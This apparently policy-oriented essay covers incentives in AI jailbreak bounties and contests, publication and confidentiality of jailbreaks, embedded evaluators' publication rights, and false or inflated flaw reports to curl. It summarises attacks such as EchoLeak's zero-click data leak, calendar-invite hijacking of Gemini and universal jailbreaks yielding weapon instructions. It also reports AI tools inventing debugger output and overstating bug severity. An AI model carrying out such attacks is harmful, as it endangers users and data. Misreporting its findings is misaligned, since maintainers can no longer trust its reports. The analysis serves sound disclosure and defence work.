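Gray Swan's rules discourage entrants from holding techniques back but don't prevent it. Bonuses for being first and tie-breaks based on speed reward early submission, and new tasks each week give entrants more chances to use what they know. The company also records every attempt, including those never submitted for judging, so entrants can keep a technique secret from it only if they haven't tried it on the platform. There is no public evidence of how often entrants hold techniques back, though an unusually strong start to a new round by returning entrants would be a sign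 of it.

Reports of flaws outside the scoring rules are harder to collect. An entrant trying to make a shopping agent buy the wrong item may notice that it gives dangerous advice about medicines, but reporting this earns no points and takes time away from the contest task. The $10,000 for unnecessary refusals shows that an organiser can pay for reports of a failure most attackers would ignore, if it has anticipated that failure. An organiser could also set aside a small prize for the best report of an unlisted flaw, to be judged after the contest.

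## Publication and confidentiality

Bounties and contests reward people for reporting a flaw to a company. Researchers can also be rewarded for publishing a flaw, even if the company doesn't think it matters. For example, they can write a paper about a jailbreak that falls outside every bounty's scope. But the rewards of publication come from readers, and few readers check whether the developer fixed the flaw.

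### What different audiences reward

Academics who publish an attack earn citations, which help them get jobs and grants. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that software could generate jailbreaks automatically and that some worked on several companies' chatbots. Researchers have cited the paper thousands of times. Three of its six authors later founded Gray Swan, and one of them, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board. All three were already at Carnegie Mellon University, so the paper was hardly the only reason for their later positions, but no bounty at the time offered comparable career benefits.

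Academic reviewers tend to ask whether an attack is new and how often it succeeds. A developer might learn more from a paper showing that last year's jailbreak still works after a supposed fix, but that paper would be harder to publish, because the priority rule gives little credit for checking old results.

Security firms publish flaws, often under brand names, to attract customers. In June 2025 Aim Security, a start-up that sold protection for AI systems, announced a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An attacker could make Copilot leak a company's data without the victim clicking on anything. The flaw was serious, but Microsoft said that no customers had been harmed, and it had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. The name mainly served to warn the makers of similar products and to advertise Aim.

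People who post jailbreaks on social media gain followers and occasionally wider fame. TIME included an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator in its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. A launch-day screenshot of a new model breaking its rules is exciting, but few people would share a post three months later saying the developer had fixed the problem.

An unfixed flaw is also more newsworthy than a fixed one, and someone who waits for the repair risks being scooped. People who want attention therefore tend to publish early, unless a conference, an employer or their own conscience makes them wait.

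### How well published jailbreaks work

Readers who want drama are unlikely to object if a paper overstates an attack's strength. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe an example in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had read that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, but when they tried it, the model agreed to help and then gave a vague, useless answer. Many earlier evaluations had counted any response other than a refusal as a success.

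StrongREJECT replaces this yes-or-no count with a score. It consists of 313 forbidden questions and an automated grader, which decides whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the answer was. The score is

(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c*) / 2,

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* are the ratings for specificity and convincingness, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model doesn't refuse, but its answer rates 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness. The older method counts a full success, while StrongREJECT gives 0.375.

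Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human judgements and found that existing ones greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. One reason they found is that jailbreaks that overcome a model's refusals tend to make it less capable. When the researchers applied jailbreaks to a model with no safety training, which would have answered anyway, its answers got worse.

Nobody can easily check whether instructions for a weapon would work, so a grader may still mistake a confident answer for a correct one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions whose answers they knew, such as mathematics problems. All eight jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. Jailbreaks may disrupt a long calculation more easily than the recall of a simple fact,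 so accuracy could fall less on some dangerous questions.

Success rates are also hard to compare between papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* that many claims about which attack is stronger, or which model is safer, are based on measurements of different things. The number of attempts alone can create a large difference. A prompt that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 40% of the time. A paper that counts the best of 50 attempts would therefore report a success rate about 40 times as high as a paper that counts single attempts of the same prompt.

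People who publish defences have similar habits. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who ran the contest for the shortest successful prompt, broke 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Most of these overstatements are probably not lies. The prompts did stop the models from refusing, so the papers correctly reported a flaw, but they overstated its severity. Souly and colleagues could retest the jailbreaks and find these errors because the jailbreaks were public, whereas outsiders may never see an exaggerated report submitted privately to a company.

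There is less evidence on whether authors warn developers before they publish. Zou, Wang and colleagues did, but there seems to be no good count of how many others do. Some who try have nowhere to send a report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with any concrete route for jailbreak reports. Both writers have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

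### How publication presses a slow company

A researcher who plans to publish can give a company a deadline. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), from two Israeli universities and the security firm SafeBreach, did this with *Invitation Is All You Need*, which showed that attackers could use a calendar invitation to take control of Google's Gemini assistant. They told Google in February 2025 and presented the work at hacker conferences in Las Vegas that August. Google introduced several fixes before the talks, and one of its managers told WIRED that the research had sped up the company's plans for new defences. The comment may have been partly courtesy, but it also implied that Google had been moving more slowly before, which the company had no need to admit.

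Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, pressed many companies at once with his Month of AI Bugs, a series in which he published a new finding almost every day in August 2025. He is the wunderwuzzi23 named in the CVE record for Claude Code. Most of the findings were prompt injection flaws in AI programming tools. Anthropic and Microsoft had already fixed flaws he described in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, had not told him of any fix more than 120 days after his report, and he published anyway. Amazon named the series in a security bulletin in October.

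The format let readers compare companies. A single post about Devin might have looked like a quarrel between a researcher and a start-up, but readers could see that other companies had fixed a dozen similar flaws, which made Cognition's silence harder to excuse. Rehberger also had a long record of valid findings, and a newcomer with the same evidence would probably not have worried anyone.

This kind of pressure is risky, since attackers can read about an unfixed flaw too. It also works badly for the most dangerous jailbreaks, because a responsible researcher can't credibly threaten to publish them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the company's model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He could complain publicly about the lack of response,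 but he could not safely show readers what he had reported.

### What the biology bounties ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for the universal jailbreaks that would be most dangerous to publish, and both require confidentiality. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that, in a new chat, made the model answer all five of the programme's biology safety questions without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme, raised the reward to $50,000, and moved it to GPT-5.6 and later models. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a confidentiality agreement if accepted.

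Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post written while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty was running. Participants must have relevant experience, be invited or accepted after applying, and sign a confidentiality agreement. The maximum reward was $15,000 in August 2024, and Anthropic raised it to $25,000 in 2025. These increases may partly compensate participants for their silence, but they could equally reflect the models becoming harder to jailbreak.

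Anthropic also runs a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare the channel's terms with those of the biology bounties.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| Open to | Accepted applicants | Invited people and accepted applicants | Anyone |
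| Confidentiality agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with consent | Only with consent | Yes, once the timing is agreed |
| Telling other developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

The confidentiality agreements are broad. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's covers jailbreaks even after the company has resolved them. For an ordinary security flaw, OpenAI asks the reporter to keep quiet only while it works on a fix.

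Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic treats the two subjects differently. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, after someone found a cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic needed to show that it could handle such reports. Anthropic may also have considered that software owners can often patch their software if a jailbreak helps someone attack it, while there is no equivalent fix for the victims of a biological weapon.

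### The case for secrecy

The argument for requiring silence has four premises:

1. A jailbreak that makes a model answer dangerous biology questions could help someone build a weapon.
2. If the finder published it, people who wanted that help could copy it before the developer stopped it.
3. The danger would continue after a fix, because the method might work on other models or, with small changes, on the repaired one.
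4. Some finders would publish too soon unless a contract prevented it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks, and that some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. These reports are evidence that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but not of how much a jailbroken model would help them, since they would also need materials and laboratory skill. Even so, a developer can't reasonably wait for proof before acting.

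The case for indefinite confidentiality depends on the third premise. A reworded jailbreak may well survive a fix, because it is hard to tell where one model flaw ends and another begins. But if the method also works on other companies' models, confidentiality protects one model's users while leaving users of the other models exposed. Those companies need to know about the method, and neither agreement clearly allows the finder to tell them.

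It also matters how easily attackers could find a jailbreak themselves. Research by one of the two writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A determined attacker would therefore gain little from one more description, but a ready-to-paste prompt would be more useful to lazy attackers, who are presumably much more numerous.

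The fourth premise is true of some people, but it supports the contract less than it seems to, because the contract binds only those who sign it. Anyone who wants to publish a dangerous prompt for fame can stay out of the programme and do so.

Even if all four premises hold, they justify secrecy only about the prompts, the methods and the harmful answers. The agreements also cover the date of a report, the severity the company gave it and how long the company took to respond, none of which is useful to an attacker.

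### The case against secrecy

Critics of the agreements also rely on four premises:

1. Finders who can't describe their work get no lasting credit for it.
2. Other researchers and developers can't learn from a finding they never see.
3. Nobody outside the company can check how it judged the finding or whether it fixed the flaw.
4. Narrower terms would prevent nearly as much harm.

Cash makes up for the loss of credit only if the company pays. Suppose a researcher expects one in ten publishable findings to pass all five of OpenAI's questions. Ignoring the smaller awards, each publishable finding is then worth an average of $5,000 inside the programme. That is a good offer for a full-time bounty hunter who doesn't need a paper, but a doctoral student who values a publication at more than $5,000 would do better to stay out. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why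 anyone would sign such an agreement when they might not even get paid.

Confidentiality prevents some of the learning that publication would allow, but not all of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about jailbreaks. If they do so, a finding can reach other large developers without its finder's help. Even then, academics and smaller companies would learn nothing and would keep looking for flaws that someone else had already found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how often its members share this information.

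The third premise matters most, because developers grade these jailbreaks against unpublished criteria. A company that advertises how well its models withstand outside testers has a reason to decide that a successful attack was not quite universal. It may also prefer to avoid a written record of a known danger, because that record could help a victim prove negligence in court. Gleave writes that even FAR.AI, with its contacts inside the companies, finds that the companies dispute severity, set their own timetables and guarantee nothing. This is one organisation's account, but outsiders can't compare it with other cases because the agreements keep those private.

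There are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI might escape human control, and the AI researcher Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. If every company grades its own safeguards and hides the failures, researchers can't tell which grading methods work.

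Supporters and critics of confidentiality disagree mainly about whether a public statement will set off a search for the same jailbreak. A company that thinks any statement will do so will want complete silence. That worry is reasonable in the week after a report, but much less so a year later, when the affected model may no longer be on sale.

### Who declines to take part

Some people give up much more than others by signing a confidentiality agreement. A security firm can't use the work to find customers, and someone with a large following has to keep their best material from their followers. People who hunt for flaws full-time give up the least, so they are probably overrepresented among those who sign. They are skilled attackers, but relying on them leaves out much of the variety that makes outside testing useful.

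The applications exclude others. OpenAI asks for a name and affiliation, which people who work under an alias for their own safety may not want to give. The lawyer who topped Gray Swan's original Arena might have struggled to show relevant experience before he entered it.

There is little direct evidence of people refusing to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, most reactions on the technology forum Hacker News were critical, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Users complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected a finding. One said the subject interested them very much but wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask." People who complain on a forum might not have applied under any terms, and satisfied participants can't discuss their experience freely. Companies could help by publishing how many accepted applicants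 decline to sign.

Researchers who decline have few good choices. Posting a dangerous jailbreak publicly is unsafe, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave know of no other safe way to report a biological jailbreak directly to developers. Many jailbreakers post their findings on X. Others presumably keep quiet, and the developer loses both the report and the researcher's goodwill.

### Delay, partial credit and wider access

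In ordinary software security, the long-standing compromise is that the finder keeps quiet for a few months while the company prepares a fix, and then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a version for jailbreaks in which the full prompts and harmful answers stay secret. Once the company has fixed the flaw, or a set period has passed, the researcher could describe the work in general terms. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw at any time.

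The set period matters because otherwise a company that decides what counts as "fixed" can prolong the silence indefinitely. It works less well if the company has tried hard to fix the flaw and failed. Even a general description might then help attackers, and an independent expert would be a better judge of what to release than the company or the reporter.

Researchers would get credit sooner if the company kept a public list of confirmed findings. The list could also stand in for CVE records, which jailbreaks can't get. Each entry might include the researcher's name, the model, the severity, and the dates of the report and the fix, but not the method. An employer could then confirm that an applicant had broken a leading model's safeguards. An entry would be worth much less to an academic than a paper, because nobody can cite an idea they can't read. But the list would take the company little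 effort to keep, and the public could see how often its safeguards fail.

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute addressed the design of what they call safeguard bypass programmes, which cover jailbreaks and similar attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies broadly welcomed the bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic but warned that triage could be expensive and that a programme does not make a model safe by itself. They advised developers to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses first, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

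The agencies left open the questions of what incentives participants need, how public a programme should be, and how companies can work together on attacks that affect several models. They also left open how to judge a flaw's severity without knowing where a model will be used. A jailbreak that matters little in a recipe chatbot could be serious in an agent with access to a laboratory's ordering system.

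*Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) reports that the agencies suggested a hybrid approach to openness, in which anyone could take part and trusted testers would get extra access. Ed Parsons is an executive at Intigriti, which sells bounty programmes, so he has an interest in companies opening more of them. But he makes a fair point that many researchers learn in public programmes. A company that accepts only experienced people depends on someone else to train them.

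A hybrid would also allow confidentiality requirements to depend on what a tester can access. A company may reasonably want to protect what testers learn from seeing an unreleased model or a list of dangerous questions. Members of the public who attack an ordinary chatbot receive no such information, so they could report under an embargo without signing anything. The forum post on AI safety bounties suggests letting newcomers show their skill in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive and therefore needs no confidentiality agreement.

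Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually hand the whole process to an independent body, much like the coordination centre that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The independent body would also grade reports against a common standard and pay rewards funded by the developers. Companies would then no longer judge their own failures. But a central store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, so the body would need unusually good security.

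### What embedded evaluators can publish

Developers' negotiations with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, show what researchers can obtain when they have more bargaining power. These evaluators assess models and safety practices broadly rather than reporting individual flaws. Publication is a large part of what they gain, because their reputation depends on telling the public things the company would not.

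In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private talks said both companies were seeking significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

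A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said some information would stay private because it could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions of METR's six evaluators, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Firms new to Anthropic get less freedom. Anthropic told Reuters that it reviews and approves their reports while they learn how its models work.

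In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of the four have described their publication terms in some detail, so these can be compared with the terms of METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended significantly on them |
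| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and facts from staff conversations that OpenAI will not formally confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently | How redactions or refusals to confirm affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

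Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal. Under Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of a promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give them employee-level access.

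Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a second safeguard. Transluce will give its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can then see whether OpenAI removed material to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

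The first major test of these rights came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Readers therefore had to take much of the reasoning on trust, though they knew this because METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

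Information about how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger, so some conflict over redactions is unavoidable. Most details of a single jailbreak are easier to separate from trade secrets. A bounty hunter could reveal that OpenAI had confirmed a universal jailbreak, how long the company took to respond, and that the prompt must stay secret, without giving away anything about training. Yet under the biology bounties, a hunter needs the company's consent to disclose even that much. METR, Apollo and Transluce had reputations to bargain with and could have publicly refused bad terms, whereas a company may never notice if an individual hunter refuses them.

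## False, inflated and withheld reports

Companies that reward flaw reports receive some false ones and never hear about some true findings. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from ordinary software, and much of it from one project, curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, writes in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and other products. He often writes about the reports curl receives, and the project has published many of the bad ones along with the good.

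### Five kinds of dishonesty

A reporter can mislead a company about whether a flaw exists, how severe it is, how many flaws there are, who found them, and what else the reporter knows.

| Kind | What the reporter does | Honest behaviour that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Describes a flaw that doesn't exist | Trusting a tool that was wrong |
| Inflation | Calls a flaw more severe than it is | Misjudging what an attacker could do |
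| Splitting | Presents one flaw as several | Not knowing that the flaws share a cause |
| Theft | Claims someone else's find | Finding the same flaw independently |
| Withholding | Keeps back a flaw, or facts that weaken the report | Not recognising a flaw, or having nowhere to report it |

The second and third columns differ in what the reporter believed. The company can't see that, but the evidence sometimes makes it fairly clear. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a report that curl received in May 2025. The report concerned a function that did not exist in curl and included fake output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program run. Someone who had only misread the code would not have had such output.

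However, an AI tool may have made up the debugger output, and the sender may have believed it. In the February conference talk that Brockmeier covered, Stenberg said that many people genuinely think ChatGPT will find a security problem if asked. These people are careless rather than dishonest, since they send claims without checking them. A careless report wastes as much of the company's time as a dishonest one, but a careless reporter might start checking if carelessness had consequences.

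Reporters who misjudge severity without bias should sometimes understate it. But in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts, Stenberg says that AI tools are too eager to call bugs vulnerabilities and that researchers almost never understate a problem. This shows bias, but not necessarily lying. Someone who has spent a week on a finding may sincerely overrate it, as researchers who publish attacks often seem to do. The line between a bug and a vulnerability is hard to draw even for the recipient. In Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, he says that he had confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was "just a bug".

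Whenever a programme counts reports, hunters can gain by splitting one finding into several. A hunter can qualify for GitHub's VIP programme with seven low-severity findings, which gives someone who has found three a reason to present them as seven. Splitting is dishonest if the hunter knows that one fix would deal with several of the reports, but with jailbreaks the hunter often can't know this.

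Stolen reports have become harder to detect. Matching wording used to suggest that one reporter had copied another, but two strangers who ask the same model the same question can send nearly the same report. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that curl now gets duplicates that match in more detail than people writing unaided could manage. A company that treats matching text as proof of theft will therefore accuse honest people.

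Withholding information is not always dishonest, because an outsider usually has no obligation to the company. It becomes dishonest when an incomplete report gives the impression of being complete. A hunter who writes that a jailbreak worked nine times but leaves out the 91 times it failed misleads the company, even though everything in the report is true.

### The company's temptation to downgrade

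The recipient of a report can be dishonest too. In July 2026, GitHub set the rewards in its public programme at $5,000 for a high-severity flaw and $2,000 for a medium one, so a reviewer who downgrades a flaw from high to medium saves the company $3,000. A reviewer can also falsely call a report a duplicate, or reject it and quietly fix the flaw.

Recipients that pay nothing for reports still save work by downgrading them. curl's maintainers have more reports than they can comfortably handle, so they have decided to raise the standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg says he aims to reject more reports of flaws that would not hurt any real user. He has announced this and given reasons, so it isn't dishonest, but a reporter whose finding would have earned a CVE record in 2025 may now get nothing for it.

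The CVE programme provides an outside check on curl. It has an appeals process, and if curl denies a record to a real vulnerability, someone else can issue one. Most model flaws can't get a CVE record, so a reporter has no similar appeal when an AI developer downgrades their jailbreak.

Inflation and downgrading encourage each other. If hunters expect a company to lower every severity rating by one level, they will rate their flaws one level higher, and reviewers who notice this will have more reason to lower the ratings. This hurts hunters who rate flaws accurately. Publishing decisions on past reports would help, because hunters and reviewers could both compare new flaws with old ones. curl's maintainers already judge severity partly by making such comparisons.

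### When a false report pays

Someone who cares only about their own gain should send a report if

*p* × *R* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the company accepts it, *R* is the reward, *c* is the cost of writing it and *L* is the loss from a rejection. The reward can include credit as well as cash, and the loss can be money, reputation points or a ban.

Suppose an AI tool has flagged some code and there is a 1% chance that the company will accept the finding as a vulnerability. The reward is $500, roughly what curl used to pay for a low-severity flaw, according to Stenberg. On average the report will earn $5, which doesn't justify an hour of writing for a reporter who values an hour at $40, but does make the report worth sending if an AI system writes it for $0.50.

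| Reporter | Expected reward | Expected cost, no penalty | Expected cost, $5 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance, written by hand | $5 | $40 | $44.95 |
| 1% chance, written by AI | $5 | $0.50 | $5.45 |
| 60% chance, written by hand | $300 | $40 | $42 |
| 60% chance, written by AI | $300 | $0.50 | $2.50 |

A $5 penalty for rejected reports therefore stops the junk again, and costs the careful reporter only $2 on average. Setting the two sides of the rule equal gives the lowest chance of success at which a report is worth sending:

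*p* = (*c* + *L*) / (*R* + *L*).

This was 8% when the reporter had to write by hand. AI lowered it to 0.1%, and the penalty raises it to about 1.1%.

The penalty for a false report has to grow with the reward. curl's top bounty was $10,000 for a critical flaw, and a 1% chance of that is worth $100, so a $5 penalty would not deter anyone. The top bounty also gives reporters a reason to exaggerate a flaw's severity. In the talk that Brockmeier covered, Stenberg called that bounty a pipe dream and added, "that's why every report is labeled critical."

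Abolishing the bounty is a less selective way to deter junk reports than a penalty. Suppose the only reward left is public credit, which a reporter values at $50. A careful reporter who writes by hand now expects $30 for $40 of work and stops. A junk reporter with an AI system expects $0.50 for $0.50 of work and is indifferent between submitting and stopping. People who report because they worry about harm will carry on, but if reporters act only from self-interest, the company loses careful manual reports at least as soon as it loses junk.

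The rule also explains some withholding. If a hunter can gain *A* by selling a finding or waiting for a higher price, reporting it has to bring in more than *A* after costs. Raising *L* to deter junk also discourages reports of real flaws that are hard to prove, because those reports also face a high risk of rejection.

### Why hunters skip the checks

Unchecked reports were a serious problem long before chatbots. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites figures from the two main platforms. Bugcrowd's public programmes marked 34.5% of submissions invalid between January 2013 and June 2015, and HackerOne's figure was 54% before it took measures against invalid submissions.

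Laszka and colleagues built a model to explain this. A hunter spends time *t* looking for possible flaws and finds *D*(*t*) of them, of which a share Φ are real. The hunter can then spend time *v* checking the findings, discard any that turn out to be false, and report the rest. If the average bounty is *b* and the hunter's time is worth *W* an hour, the hunter's gain is

*b* × Φ × *D*(*t*) − *W* × (*t* + *v*).

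In this formula, checking only reduces the hunter's payoff. The hunter gets paid for every real flaw, whether or not anyone checked it first, and loses nothing on false ones, so the best choice is *v* = 0. In the submission rule, *c* and *L* are both zero, so every finding with any chance of success is worth sending.

They compared three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only hunters whose past reports were valid often enough. A rate limit caps how many reports each hunter can send. A validation reward, as they call it, raises bounties but deducts a fixed amount for every invalid report, so it works like *L*.

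| Remedy | Company's gain if all hunters check well | Gain if some check badly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

These are the best results each remedy achieved across the settings tested, compared with no policy. The deduction does best in a mixed group because each hunter decides how much checking is worthwhile, while a threshold forces people who are slow at checking to spend too long on it or leave. The rate limit was also easy to set badly, and a bad limit left the company worse off than having no limit. All three remedies could drive hunters away if bounties were very low, which is a reason for caution in a safety bounty that pays little.

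The percentages come from invented inputs, such as a valid report being worth ten times what it costs to process, so only the comparison is informative. The model also assumes that a hunter who checks a finding learns for certain whether it is real. That is reasonable for most software bugs but doubtful for a harmful answer that two reviewers might judge differently. The model covers only invalid reports, so a company can't use it to work out how to stop splitting, theft or withholding.

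### curl with and without a bounty

curl opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. By the time it ended, Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in payments, most recently from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that collects money from companies. For years, a little over 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 that fell below 5%. In other words, the maintainers used to work through five or six other reports for each real vulnerability, and then they had to work through at least 19.

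The false reports also took longer to reject as they became better written. In December 2023, a HackerOne user with a decent reputation reported a memory error in curl, in good English and with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error. He asked the reporter where it was, received several more hallucinations, and closed the report that afternoon.

The curl project tried milder measures before ending its bounty. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public ridicule helped a little. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports, because GitHub's system lacked features it needed, such as a way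 to publish invalid reports.

By late April, Stenberg said, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Nearly all were written with AI, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. That confirmation rate was at least three times higher than in 2025, so the project was receiving at least six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities as in a similar period that year. The maintainers could reject the false reports of 2025, but they felt obliged to fix real vulnerabilities, and they became so tired that they refused all vulnerability reports in July. Only one person seems to have tried to get around the closure, by emailing Stenberg's private address, and Stenberg ignored the email.

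### Whether ending the bounty helped

Some evidence suggests that ending payments stopped the junk reports. Reports to curl dropped substantially in February. They rose to a record rate after curl went back to HackerOne in March, but the junk did not return, so the change of platform can't be the whole explanation. Paid programmes were still struggling that month. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality.

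But AI tools improved in the same months, and other projects saw the same change. In *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, Stenberg says that more than twenty open-source projects had told him they too were getting more reports of decent quality. Cancelled bounties can't explain the change at all of them. Money alone doesn't explain the earlier flood of reports either. HackerOne's figures showed curl's reports rising sharply while those of other paying projects, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. A member of Stenberg's audience in February worked on a project that had never paid for reports, yet had seen a 600% increase.

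Six weeks after the bounty ended, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026* that it was too early for definite conclusions, though no reporter had questioned the missing reward. No one could compare curl with and without a bounty over the same period, so the effect of money remains unknown. Better tools are probably the main reason for the rise in quality. We also can't tell whether payment had been crowding out more conscientious reporters, because the people who reported in 2026 may not be the same people who reported earlier.

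We can be more confident that a well-known project can get a great many true reports without paying for them, at least while AI makes them easy to produce. curl still offers credit in a CVE record, and finding a flaw in such famous software looks good on a CV. A developer that offers neither cash nor public credit for a jailbreak shouldn't expect the same result.

Reporters continued to inflate their findings even when they were not paid. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received turned out to be "just a bug". These reporters had found a real problem but wrongly called it a vulnerability. Some may have wanted a CVE record, but many had probably accepted their AI tool's classification.

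### What Anthropic's scanner sent

In the autumn of 2026 curl enrolled in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important open-source code for vulnerabilities. On 5 November the scanner sent its first results, which claimed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low. Stenberg reports what the maintainers decided:

| Decision | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
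| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Still, 41 of the 45 findings identified something that needed fixing, so few were invented. Inflated findings were more common. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the findings, nearly twice their share in other reports that year.

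Anthropic earned no bounty for these findings. It does publish a running total of the vulnerabilities it has disclosed, and a bigger total is good advertising, but nothing suggests that anyone exaggerated on purpose. Stenberg thinks AI tools and human reporters are both bad at judging when a bug is a vulnerability. curl's stricter standard also explains part of the gap. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had a similar problem. Stenberg reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in May, and the maintainers agreed with one.

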